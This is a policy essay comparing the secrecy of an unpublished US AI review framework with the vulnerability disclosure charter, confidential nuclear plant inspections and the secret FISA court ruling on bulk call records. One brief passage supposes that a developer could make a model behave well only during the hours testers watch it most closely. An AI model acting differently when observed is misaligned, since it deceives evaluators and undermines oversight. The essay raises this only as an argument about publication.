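*Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, by the privacy group EPIC, traces the process to a 2008 presidential directive on cybersecurity, which EPIC obtained only after five years of litigation. Officials wrote the procedure itself in 2010 and classified even its existence.

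For the first three years, agencies did not follow the disclosure process. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, said that only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it found, and not in the way the document required, according to Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. This is the danger Fuller warned of, because people outside the government did not know about the procedure and so could not complain that agencies were ignoring it.

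The secrecy began to break down in April 2014 because of Heartbleed, a flaw in software that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt traffic. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years and had exploited it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this and, to support the denial, revealed that the government had a process "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities". It did not mention that agencies had not followed the process until recently. Daniel described the process in a blog post as disciplined and rigorous, but the White House did not publish the text of the process.

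The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, requested the records under FOIA on May 6, 2014, and sued the NSA and ODNI on July 1. The first batch arrived in December, heavily blacked out, according to Mozilla's *VEP History* (2017). The government at first said the policy was classified and too sensitive to release. In September 2015 it gave EFF a redacted copy of the 13-page document, according to Threatpost's *Government Releases Policy on Vulnerability Discovery and Disclosure*.

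Officials had removed every reference to "offensive" use of flaws, meaning use for hacking. According to EFF, they claimed that even admitting to this use would damage national security. EFF responded by listing many occasions when officials had already discussed it in public. In a sworn statement for the government, Hudson (2016) described reviewing the classified document again after reading EFF's motion. On January 14, 2016, the government released a new version with most of the text restored.

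Government lawyers defended the remaining redactions under Exemptions 1 and 3 in *Defendants' Reply in Support of Their Motion for Summary Judgment* (2016). The government also claims these exemptions for the AI framework. Judge Richard Seeborg read the document in private and ruled for the government in March 2016. Courthouse News reported that he found officials had never made the redacted passages public, and that he let the NSA withhold the names of some people and small offices involved.

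EFF therefore lost in court after obtaining nearly everything it had asked for. It gained more from the government having to defend each redaction than from the judgment. Protect Democracy could benefit from the same pressure, but it has less evidence. EFF's best evidence was that officials had already talked about the supposed secrets, whereas White House officials have said very little about the contents of the AI framework. The law on official disclosure thus gives an agency a reason to explain itself as little as possible.

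### The 2017 charter

The Trump administration published a revised procedure, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, on November 15, 2017. Under it, agencies should disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes.

Ten departments and offices sit on the board that decides whether to disclose a flaw: the Departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. Some mainly want to break into computers, while others mainly want to protect them. The NSA, which does both, is part of the Defense Department and acts as the secretariat. A member of the White House's National Security Council staff directs the process.

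Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in a router that a foreign ministry uses and that thousands of American clinics also use. The NSA sends the secretariat a description with a recommendation to disclose or withhold, and the charter then sets these deadlines:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The secretariat notifies the other agencies | 1 business day |
| Agencies with an interest agree or object | 5 business days |
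| Specialists from the agencies try to settle an objection | 7 business days |
| The board decides, by a vote if it cannot agree | As quickly as possible |
| The NSA tells the router's maker, if the decision is to disclose | 7 business days where possible |
| The board reconsiders a flaw it has withheld | Every year |

If criminals or a foreign government start using the flaw, the agencies look at it again without waiting for the annual review.

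An annex lists four groups of questions the board should consider. The first concerns defence: how widely people use the router, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how much damage an attacker could do with it, and whether the maker could repair it and customers would install the repair. The second concerns the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, including whether the agencies have another way in. The other two cover the government's relations with industry and with foreign partners. Readers can dispute whether these are the right questions, but the annex gives no weights or passing score, so two boards could answer every question identically and still decide differently.

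The board can also choose an option between full disclosure and silence, such as warning only selected organisations, limiting how agencies use the flaw, or tipping off the maker indirectly. A selective warning raises much the same problem as early access to an AI model, since a clinic that isn't warned stays exposed without knowing it.

An agency that loses the vote can appeal through the National Security Council. The router's maker and the clinics have no appeal.

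Some flaws never reach the board. A nondisclosure agreement with the seller or foreign partner who supplied a flaw may prevent the government from disclosing it. The charter also exempts certain sensitive operations and leaves the details to a classified annex. Agencies must report exempt flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they have, but they do not have to tell the public.

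### What publication cost

There seems to be no public evidence that the 2016 release or the 2017 charter harmed an operation, and no official appears to have claimed that either did. By itself, this is weak evidence that they did no harm, because an agency that lost access to a foreign network would be unlikely to announce it.

Officials had predicted that national security would suffer if they admitted to using flaws for hacking. They made the admission in January 2016, and less than two years later another administration voluntarily published a charter that described the process more fully. This suggests that the first release had not done serious damage. White House cybersecurity coordinator Rob Joyce, who published the charter, had previously led the NSA's hacking unit and knew what the agency stood to lose.

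According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), Joyce argued that the government needs to keep some flaws secret to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". He held that it could defend this practice openly without revealing the particular flaws.

It is also hard to see how the charter would help a spy. A foreign engineer who learns that American agencies have five business days to object still does not know which router has the flaw. Errata Security's *Some notes on NSA's 0day handling process* (2015) guessed from the first redacted copy that the missing passages described hacking and contained nothing surprising. Foreign governments had presumably guessed the same. Partly for that reason, publication did little harm, and publishing a procedure that adversaries had not already worked out might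 do more.

The serious damage in this period came from a set of hacking tools that someone stole from the NSA and posted online. In May 2017, attackers used one of them to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals. The Washington Times (2017) linked the charter's release to growing concern about these losses and about the government's hoarding of flaws. Publishing the procedure let outsiders ask whether the agencies had given enough weight to the risk of theft, though it would not have prevented this one.

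### What outsiders still cannot check

Officials have said they disclose more than 90 percent of the flaws that go through the process. In November 2015 the NSA put its own figure at 91 percent, according to Softpedia's *The EFF and the NSA are caught in a heated legal battle* (2016). These percentages do not show how many flaws the agencies kept, how dangerous those were, or how long an agency used a flaw before disclosing it.

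To get better numbers, Congress passed a law in 2019 requiring ODNI to give the intelligence committees a classified report each year on how many flaws agencies submitted, exempted and disclosed. An unclassified appendix must list how many flaws the agencies disclosed and how many of those the makers then fixed. The appendices are supposed to be public and to go back to 2018.

Only one annual report on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) seems to have been published, and only in part. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which Senator Ron Wyden posted in early 2025, lists 39 disclosures for fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws officials had reviewed in earlier years. The number repaired is "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

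These figures cannot confirm the 90 percent claim. If agencies disclosed nine in ten of the new flaws they reviewed that year, the 29 disclosures mean they reviewed about 32 and kept three secret. If they disclosed only half, they kept 29 secret. The appendix is consistent with both, and it omits the exempt flaws.

Officials had decided at least once to keep each of the ten older flaws. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, inferred that they had judged the risk acceptable at every earlier review. Nobody outside the government knows how many years officials kept these flaws. A 2017 RAND study of one set of flaws that a private seller had offered to the government found that they generally lasted seven years or more before someone reported or accidentally removed them.

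Moussouris also doubts that the board can estimate the risks well. Microsoft may know how many customers use a piece of faulty code, but not how many other companies have built that code into medical devices or cash machines. The government probably knows less. A published list of questions does not show whether officials answer them competently. The same problem would remain if the White House published the AI framework but kept the NSA's tests secret.

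An aide to Wyden told Zetter Zero Day that the public still cannot tell how often the agencies agree, how often those that want to exploit a flaw outvote those that want it fixed, or how many decisions follow an appeal. Officials could publish most of these totals without identifying any flaw. Very small numbers might reveal something about the size of the stockpile, but officials could then publish ranges or wait a few years.

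Reform advocates still thought the charter was worth having. New America's Open Technology Institute had long pressed for changes to the process, and its policy analyst Andi Wilson welcomed the charter in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017). Because the charter is public, critics can identify its exemption for nondisclosure agreements as a loophole. The public text also gave Congress something specific to require reports on.

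Apart from the reporting duty, the process is a policy that a president can change, but the administration must notify the intelligence committees of any change. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, warned in early 2025 that the second Trump administration, which had promised more offensive hacking, might make secrecy the default. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

Healey and Daniel argued in *After the Flood* (September 2026) that the process needs to change because AI will soon uncover a large number of flaws. A board that debates flaws one at a time will struggle if they arrive by the thousand. GOLD EAGLE, the government's new clearinghouse, is meant to help with the repairs. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said officials had oversold it, though it could help organisations decide what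 to fix first.

### How far the example applies to AI releases

The charter shows that the government can publish who decides, on what grounds and by when, even for some of its most sensitive cyber work. This is a precedent for the proposal to publish the AI framework and classify only the test items and sensitive results. Anyone defending the framework's secrecy would have to explain why its procedure is more dangerous to reveal than the charter's.

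Withholding the AI framework from the public does little to stop developers from exploiting it, because those with the most capable models have already seen the text. The risk of exploitation is still a possible reason to treat the framework differently from the process for software flaws, since a developer could exploit the AI procedure, whereas a router's maker cannot exploit a process it takes no part in. For example, if the framework gave the hours when testers watch a model most closely, a developer might arrange for the model to behave well then.

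The charter also governs only what agencies do with their own knowledge. The router's maker has no duties under it and does not need to read it to plan a product launch. An AI developer needs the framework to decide whether and when to submit a model and how to guard it during the review. The case for publication is therefore stronger for AI releases, since officials published the charter even though software makers had no such need for it.

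The case for classifying individual decisions is weaker for AI models than for software flaws. If the NSA announced that it had kept a flaw in a certain router secret, engineers would start looking for it, and the maker would probably fix it. Knowing only that an AI model is above the threshold would help an attacker very little. An AI review that exactly copied the charter's division between public and classified information would therefore keep more secret than it needs to.

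## Confidential inspections and secret threat assumptions at nuclear plants

Nuclear power gives defenders of the AI framework's secrecy their best support. For more than forty years, industry engineers have inspected American plants and written blunt reports that the public cannot read. The people who run the plants say the inspections work partly because the reports stay private. The government also requires each plant to be able to repel a specified armed attack, but publishes only a general description of it.

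### How the industry inspects itself

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that utilities had to do more than comply with regulations, and urged them to write and enforce stricter standards for themselves. The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Devanney, who writes about nuclear power on Substack, points out that no law or executive order created it.

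According to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, a team from the institute (INPO) at the time evaluated each plant about once every 17 months. The team compared the plant with goals that went beyond the legal minimum, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces. The NRC licenses plants, inspects them and can fine their owners. INPO had no such powers and relied on pressure from other utilities.

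The political scientist Joseph Rees studied this pressure in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO gave each plant a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Rees quotes a utility executive who described a yearly meeting where INPO's president showed all the chief executives each company's latest result, by name. Chief executives had to attend the meeting on plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). One of them, Michael Morris of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear reactors but knew less about its coal plants.

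Utilities had reason to care about each other's plants, because a second serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the law on nuclear liability, reactor owners also share the cost of a large accident at any one reactor. In 1979 most utilities sold electricity only in their own territory, so they lost little by telling each other about their mistakes.

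INPO also sent its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored company that insures plants against property damage and the cost of buying replacement power. An insurer that reads a bad report can charge more or refuse cover. Devanney thinks an American plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so membership is voluntary only in theory. But that pressure comes from companies that would have to pay for an accident, whereas a developer deciding whether to join the AI review has to consider officials who control exports.

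### The argument from candour

INPO officials gave GAO several reasons for keeping the reports private. Plant staff would speak less openly if the public could read what they said. A utility that faced public criticism would become defensive and aim only to meet the rules, whereas INPO wanted it to exceed them. The reports also list mainly shortcomings against a very high standard, so a good plant could look dangerous.

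Suppose a shift supervisor tells a visiting engineer that the night crew often skips a valve check. The engineer can find out why, and perhaps warn other plants that have the same awkward valve. If the supervisor expected the remark to appear in a newspaper, the company's lawyer would probably sit in on the interview and the supervisor would describe only the official procedure.

INPO also keeps its findings partly separate from regulatory enforcement. According to GAO, the NRC's inspectors could read the reports at the plant but could not take them away, copy them or use them as a basis for regulatory action. A utility still could not hide a serious danger by reporting it only to INPO, because the inspectors had to check that the utility had separately reported any significant safety problem to the NRC.

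The argument reached the courts after the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group, asked the NRC in 1984 for a series of INPO reports. INPO had provided the reports voluntarily, and they drew on candid comments by plant employees, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). The NRC refused under Exemption 4, which the government now also cites to withhold its messages about trusted partners.

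Under the test that courts then used, the NRC had to show that disclosure would harm either INPO's competitive position or the government's ability to get useful information. A trial judge twice accepted that disclosure would harm the NRC's work. Both times, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington wanted better evidence, according to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992). One difficulty was that the NRC could legally force utilities to supply such information, so it might lose nothing if they stopped volunteering it.

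The full appeals court then changed the test by seven votes to four. It reasoned that the government mainly needs information to be reliable when it compels a company to provide it, but needs the company to keep cooperating when the information is volunteered. The court therefore held that the government may withhold any volunteered business information that its owner would not customarily make public. The NRC no longer had to prove that disclosing a particular report would do harm.

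The court accepted a version of INPO's argument as a general rule, though nobody proved in the case that plant employees would have stopped talking. The four dissenters objected that the rule applied regardless of what kind of information the public was asking for, which here was about the safety of nuclear plants. The public has a much stronger interest in that than in most business records.

The Supreme Court declined to review *Critical Mass* in 1993. FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020) explains that the Court's 2019 ruling on shops' food stamp sales rejected the framework the appeals court had used, so *Critical Mass* now matters mainly for its reasoning.

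That reasoning supports keeping secret what an AI developer tells reviewers about its model. An engineer who admits that a safeguard fails one time in fifty is in much the same position as the shift supervisor. But the reasoning doesn't support withholding the framework's text, because officials wrote it rather than learning it from developers in confidence. Publishing the length of the review, for example, won't make a developer less frank about its model.

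### What the private reports cost the public

The NRC issues public notices about safety problems that could affect several plants. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about incorrectly set relief valves at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system. The NRC dropped the notice after INPO sent its members a report. Other plants could then check their valves, but people living nearby might never learn that the problem was widespread.

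The NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year, so roughly one warning in 16 never reached the public. The damage was limited because utilities had to file public reports of events directly with the NRC. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices whether or not INPO had sent a similar warning. This seems right, since it would have warned the public without exposing anything employees had told INPO in confidence.

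### Whether INPO made plants safer

American plants ran much better in the years after Three Mile Island, and Rees gave INPO a large share of the credit. The size of that share is hard to determine because every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members, and because the NRC required new equipment and better training during the same years. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits later improvements jointly to the utilities' own safety culture, the NRC and INPO, and NEI is an industry body with good reason to praise INPO.

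Later research on a different question had a better comparison. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared the reactors that utilities had sold to independent power companies, about half of the country's total, with those that stayed with their old owners. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved. Commercial incentives may therefore explain part of the industry's progress too, which makes INPO's contribution even harder to estimate.

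Devanney argues that INPO was far more effective than the NRC because its inspectors were experienced plant operators who knew where to look for trouble. That may well be true, and it is a reason to hire good inspectors, but it doesn't show that their reports have to be secret.

Even good inspections of a plant's management can miss faults in its equipment. In the early 1980s the NRC sent teams to examine how plants were managed, much as INPO did. One team visited the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1984. Later, a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the system that supplied water to cool the reactor, and the NRC replaced its management inspections with detailed inspections of safety equipment.

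Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the best evidence on whether INPO could have worked alone. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the chairman and president soon left. Pressure from other executives had not been enough until the NRC closed the plant. The case also counts in INPO's favour, because INPO had recognised the problem long before the shutdown and helped bring about management changes that the NRC would have found hard to order.

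A regulator may also rely too much on private inspectors. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". In 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. But the NRC had cut its special management inspections from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing similar work.

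### The attack a plant must be able to repel

Private guards protect American nuclear plants, and the NRC decides what kind of attack they must be able to defeat, known as the "design basis threat". The NRC's first rule defining this threat, published in 1977, covered saboteurs with hand-held weapons and perhaps some inside information. The agency added vehicle bombs in 1994, a year after terrorists used one at the World Trade Center.

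After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC strengthened the requirements by order, and on April 29, 2003 it told plants to prepare for a more dangerous enemy. It had consulted government agencies and the industry but did not invite public comment, and it kept the details secret. It could withhold them because Congress had created a category of secret called safeguards information for sensitive details about security at nuclear sites. The NRC did disclose in the Federal Register that the orders existed, and by the end of October 2004 it had approved every plant's revised security plan (NRC 2009).

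The consumer group Public Citizen and a Californian group called San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace sued the NRC, arguing that it had changed a public rule without following the legally required procedure. The suit ended when the NRC agreed to follow that procedure. In August 2005 Congress also told the NRC to revise the rule and to consider 12 matters, including suicide attacks, attackers helped by several employees, and attacks from the water and the air.

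The NRC published a proposal that November and received 919 comments, nearly all of them from individuals. It issued the final rule in March 2007 and explained its choices in *Design Basis Threat* (2007). The public rule requires plants to be ready for attackers who are willing to die, who may have help from an insider, and who may arrive by land or water at several points at once. The attackers may also set off a vehicle bomb as part of the assault or attack the plant's computers. The rule omits the number of attackers and the size of the bomb. Details such as particular weapons and ammunition are in separate documents, which only people with clearance and a professional reason can read.

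Publishing the general terms helped improve them. The proposed rule referred to attackers operating as "one or more teams". Commenters pointed out that a plant might read this as a choice and prepare for one team while ignoring the possibility of three. They could spot this possible loophole without knowing how many attackers the NRC had in mind. The NRC did not agree that the phrase was necessarily ambiguous, but it rewrote the passage to require plants to prepare for a single group, several groups, and individuals attacking separately.

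### The charge of secret rulemaking

Some commenters accused the NRC of turning secret orders into a secret rule. They argued that the agency could change the real requirements whenever it liked, because the public text had no numbers. They also objected that the NRC had shown drafts of the protected documents to the nuclear industry. It had shared them with New Jersey and Illinois too, which had obtained clearance and shown a need to know.

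The NRC replied that the public rule contained everything a plant legally had to do, and that the protected documents were only guidance. It pointed out that members of the public had commented on the number of attackers and the size of bombs without seeing the secret figures. It also said it had not shared the drafts to get the industry's comments on the rule, and had received no private comments.

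The reply is only partly convincing. Suppose the protected document describes eight attackers and a plant prepares for five. The guidance may not be legally binding, but the NRC has to approve the plant's security plan and tests it in mock attacks, so the plant would be unwise to plan for fewer than eight. Industry commenters evidently thought the documents mattered, because they asked the NRC to make them part of the rule so that companies could help change them. The NRC refused, partly because including the documents in the rule might have forced it to publish them.

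Still, the public rule limits what the NRC can do in secret. The NRC may privately raise or lower the assumed number of attackers, but only within the rule's scope. To stop requiring plants to defend against attacks from the water, for example, it would have to change the rule openly.

Public Citizen and Mothers for Peace went back to court, joined by the State of New York. They mainly objected that the rule did not require plants to defend against aircraft. Two of the three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the rule in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). They accepted that private guards cannot be expected to shoot down an airliner, that other government agencies protect the airspace, and that the NRC had ordered measures to limit the damage from a crash.

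The challengers also objected that the NRC had relied on information the public could not see. All three judges rejected this argument. Agencies must normally disclose the facts behind a rule, but here Congress had specifically allowed the NRC to keep safeguards information secret.

Judge Sidney Thomas agreed on that point but would have made the NRC reconsider the threat from aircraft. The NRC had relied on engineering studies that it said confirmed a crash was unlikely to damage a reactor's core and release enough radioactivity to harm the public. Thomas found that studies in the court record, including some the NRC had commissioned, showed that some plants might not survive an airliner's impact. He could make this argument in public because the NRC had published its decision and its reasons. The challengers lost because the majority deferred to the agency, as courts usually do on technical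 matters, but anyone can read the judges' competing arguments and decide which is better.

### What the AI framework lacks

In both nuclear examples, the secret part sits beneath laws and institutions that the public can see.

| Feature | Nuclear plants | AI framework |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Atomic Energy Act | The executive order names none |
| Body in charge | NRC, which licenses every plant | A group of officials from several agencies, with no licensing power |
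| General terms | Published after public comment | A short public order, with the framework itself unpublished |
| Law allowing secrecy | Congress's rules on safeguards information | Mainly the president's order on classification |
| Who may read the secret part | Plant operators and others with clearance and a need to know | Companies that officials chose to brief |
| Court review | Critics challenged the threat rule directly | A challenge would be difficult, though a suit for the text is under way |

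The nuclear example supports classifying the NSA's benchmark and publishing most of the framework. The NRC keeps secret how many attackers a plant must defeat and what they carry, and the nearest equivalent for AI is the benchmark. The framework is mainly a procedure, and the NRC publishes its rules on comparable matters. A defender could say that the AI arrangement also pairs a public rule, the executive order, with a protected document, the framework, but the framework contains a different kind of information from the document the NRC protects.

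The defender's better reply is that nuclear plants need a licence and AI models do not, so a voluntary review should not need a statute and a regulator behind it. On this view, INPO is a closer comparison because it is private and formally voluntary. It also seems to have done a lot of good.

INPO worked alongside a regulator, however. The Peach Bottom case suggests that its private criticism was much more effective once the NRC had acted. An act of Congress also created the shared liability that gave utilities a reason to police each other. AI developers share some risks, because a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring regulation for all of them. But they compete for the same customers and engineers, so they have much more to lose by admitting weaknesses to each other than the utilities did.

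Developers may also be reluctant to admit weaknesses to the government. A plant could be frank with INPO partly because INPO could not punish it and the NRC's inspectors could not base regulatory action on INPO's report. In the AI review, developers speak directly to the government, and the Commerce Department, which joined the talks about GPT-5.6, can restrict a model under export law. Anthropic lost two models for weeks after officials learned about a weakness in one of them from another company's researchers. A developer that finds a similar weakness before meeting reviewers has a reason to keep quiet, even if the reviewers tell the press nothing.

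Officials could reduce this problem by promising not to use what a developer volunteers as grounds for an export order, except in an emergency. The framework may already contain such a promise, but outsiders cannot tell. If it does, publishing the promise would let developers hold officials to it, and would show those that missed the August briefing that they could speak freely.

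## The secret court reading behind bulk telephone records

From 2006 to 2015 the NSA collected records of nearly all telephone calls in the United States under a law that did not appear to allow it. A secret court had approved the collection, and officials had told committees of Congress about it. The programme was therefore subject to review by other branches of government, which the AI framework lacks, as far as the public knows. Once opponents could argue against the programme in open court, an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise it.

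### The word "relevant"

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for an order to obtain "any tangible things", including business records. By 2006 the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an authorised investigation. For example, agents investigating a man they suspected of planning a bombing could ask for his file from a car-rental company. Congress excluded "threat assessments", in which agents look for dangers before they have facts pointing to a specific one.

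Congress created the court in 1978 to rule on requests for wiretaps in foreign-intelligence cases. Its judges usually meet in secret and hear only from the government, much as an ordinary judge does when police ask for a search warrant. In 2004 the government began asking the court to approve whole programmes as well. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), former judges said they were comfortable hearing one side on individual requests, but opposing views would have greatly helped them with new programmes.

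The NSA had been collecting call records in bulk since late 2001 on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the court approved the programme under section 215. Telephone companies then sent the NSA new records every day, showing which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept the records for five years.

An analyst could start from a number that officials reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, then look up every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and so on for three steps. If each number had been in contact with 40 others, one search could reach more than 65,000 numbers. The government argued that all call records were relevant because it could not know in advance which calls would matter, and so needed the records of all of them.

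The court's 2006 order set detailed rules for using the records, but no judge wrote an opinion explaining why section 215 allowed their collection. The government's application had relied heavily on a 2004 opinion that dealt with internet records under a different provision. The court first explained its reading of section 215 in August 2013, after a leak exposed the programme.

### Who knew

The court had to renew its approval every 90 days, and the intelligence and judiciary committees received regular reports. Before Congress voted in 2010 on extending section 215, the executive provided a classified paper that any member could read. Members had to read it in a secure room within a limited time, without their staff, and could not discuss the programme with staff afterwards. In 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not show a similar paper to representatives outside the committee, according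 to *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit appeals court's ruling on the programme.

During the 2011 debate, Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how officials were interpreting the law. He later explained that Senate rules had barred him from giving specifics. Someone who heard his warning could have read the whole act without discovering that the problem was how officials interpreted the word "relevant".

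Wyden and three other senators proposed an amendment to make the government's legal interpretations public, as the Congressional Record (2011) shows, but Congress extended the law without it. Officials had promised in 2009 to set up a process for releasing the court's significant opinions. Two and a half years later, senators complained to the attorney general that the process had produced "literally zero results", according to an archived page from Wyden's website.

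### The leak and the ruling

On June 5, 2013, The Guardian published an order to the telephone company Verizon that NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The ACLU, a Verizon customer, sued six days later. It could hardly have sued without the leak. Earlier that year, the Supreme Court had rejected a challenge to another surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was watching them.

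The oversight board, an independent agency within the executive branch, concluded in a January 2014 report that section 215 did not authorise the programme, although two of its five members did not join it in that conclusion. The records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and calling them all "relevant" removed any limit from the word. The law also gave the FBI, not the NSA, the power to obtain records, and it did not provide for orders to hand over future records day by day.

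The board found the programme had "minimal value" against terrorism. It could not identify any threat to the United States where the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. It had sometimes given investigators extra leads on known suspects, or reassured them that a foreign plot had no American connection.

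The ACLU lost at first, when Judge William Pauley heard both sides in December 2013 and accepted the government's reading of the law. On May 7, 2015, three judges of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court based in New York, unanimously disagreed with him.

The government pointed out that courts let investigators demand large numbers of records to find a few useful ones. In one case a grand jury obtained applications for all money orders above $1,000 from Western Union's main agent in Kansas City, covering more than two years. The Second Circuit replied that the facts of an investigation or a fixed period had limited every such demand. The telephone orders had neither limit, and the government could not say which investigation all those calls were relevant to. Its reading would also have let it collect everyone's financial and medical records. The judges called this idea of relevance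 "unprecedented and unwarranted".

The appeals court did not decide whether the programme was constitutional. It also did not stop the programme, because section 215 was about to expire and Congress was debating its future. In June the surveillance court, which the ruling did not bind, rejected the appeals court's reasoning, and the Supreme Court never settled the disagreement. But Congress ended bulk collection that same June in the USA FREEDOM Act. A House report quoted by the national security blog emptywheel said that one aim was to restore "meaningful limits" on what counted as relevant, consistent with the appeals court's opinion. The view that the secret reading was a mistake therefore has strong support, though not all judges shared it.

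### The defence of the programme

Defenders could say that all three branches had approved the program. The executive ran it under written rules with regular audits, the court had renewed it 41 times by 2015, and Congress had twice extended section 215 after offering at least some members a chance to read about it. The oversight board saw no evidence of bad faith by any official. Defenders could add that publishing the court's reading would have warned terrorists that the NSA had a record of their calls, and some might have stopped using telephones.

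Disclosure did risk warning targets, but officials themselves gave a reason to doubt that the programme depended on secrecy. In 2015, two years after it became public, they were still telling the appeals court that national security required it, though they may have thought it less useful than before. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board thought the government should have said openly, when Congress was extending section 215, that it meant to use the law for bulk collection. That would have revealed that the NSA held the records, but not whose numbers it was searching for.

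The claim that Congress had approved the court's reading is weaker. Judges often presume that when Congress extends a law unchanged, it accepts how courts have interpreted it. The Second Circuit explained that this presumption makes sense for published interpretations, because people who dislike one can ask their representatives to change the law. In this case, the public didn't know about the court's reading, and many members of Congress knew little about it. The same objection would apply to secret committee briefings on the AI framework.

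### Why the reviewers missed the problem

Nobody in the surveillance court had the job of arguing that the government was wrong. The court's legal staff looked for flaws in each application, but they worked for the judges and did not act as opposing lawyers. An opposing lawyer would probably have asked at the first hearing which investigation the records were relevant to, which was the central question in the case the government eventually lost.

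The many renewals were also less reassuring than they might seem, because a judge with no opposing side to hear and no written explanation to read could easily assume that earlier judges had settled the legal question. Secret review was of some use, since judges did act when the government reported that the NSA had broken the programme's rules. But it seems to have worked better for checking compliance than for examining whether the law allowed the programme at all.

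In an ordinary case the losing side can appeal, but here the government won and the telephone customers did not know about the case. The telephone companies had a limited right to challenge orders. The higher surveillance court, which hears appeals, issued only two decisions between 1978 and early 2014.

Open argument does not guarantee the right answer. Pauley heard both sides and still ruled for the government, and the Second Circuit said only that hearing from opponents might partly explain why it disagreed with the surveillance court. The public case had other advantages too. Pauley published his reasons, the ACLU could appeal, and the appeals judges could use the oversight board's detailed analysis, which they quoted at length.

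### The 2015 reforms and a missed deadline

The USA FREEDOM Act tried to correct both the secrecy and the one-sidedness. The U.S. Code's *Declassification of significant decisions, orders, and opinions* requires the Director of National Intelligence to review each of the court's opinions that contains a significant interpretation of law and publish it "to the greatest extent practicable". Officials may remove sensitive passages. If national security requires them to withhold an entire opinion, they must publish a summary of its legal interpretation.

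The court must also appoint an outside advocate when a request raises a novel or significant legal question, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. These advocates have argued about how long the government could keep the old call records and whether it could use a "highly sensitive technique" to collect messages, according to EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*. But the judges largely decide for themselves whether to appoint one. In 2017 the presiding judge ruled on a difficult question about internet surveillance without an advocate, and emptywheel (2017) complained that she had not even considered appointing one.

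According to the ACLU, the government maintains that the publication duty does not cover opinions from before 2015. The ACLU argued that the Constitution gives the public a right to read those opinions, but the Supreme Court declined to hear that claim, over a dissent by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Sonia Sotomayor.

The duty has faced its hardest test this year. On March 17, 2026, the court approved another year of surveillance under section 702, which lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies also pick up messages that Americans send to those foreigners. A court that meets in secret can evidently still rule against the government. This one objected to tools that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals and records, according to VPNLab's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026),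 a summary of a WIRED report.

The administration had 180 days to publish the opinion. It had released the previous year's on time, on September 12, 2025 (ODNI, 2025). This time it missed the deadline, Baratta (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. The Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked for the opinion by May 15, also without success. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) argues that the government is breaking the law. Jay Clayton, the official responsible for declassification, also chairs the White House task force on AI. Before his confirmation, he said the government was working hard to declassify the opinion.

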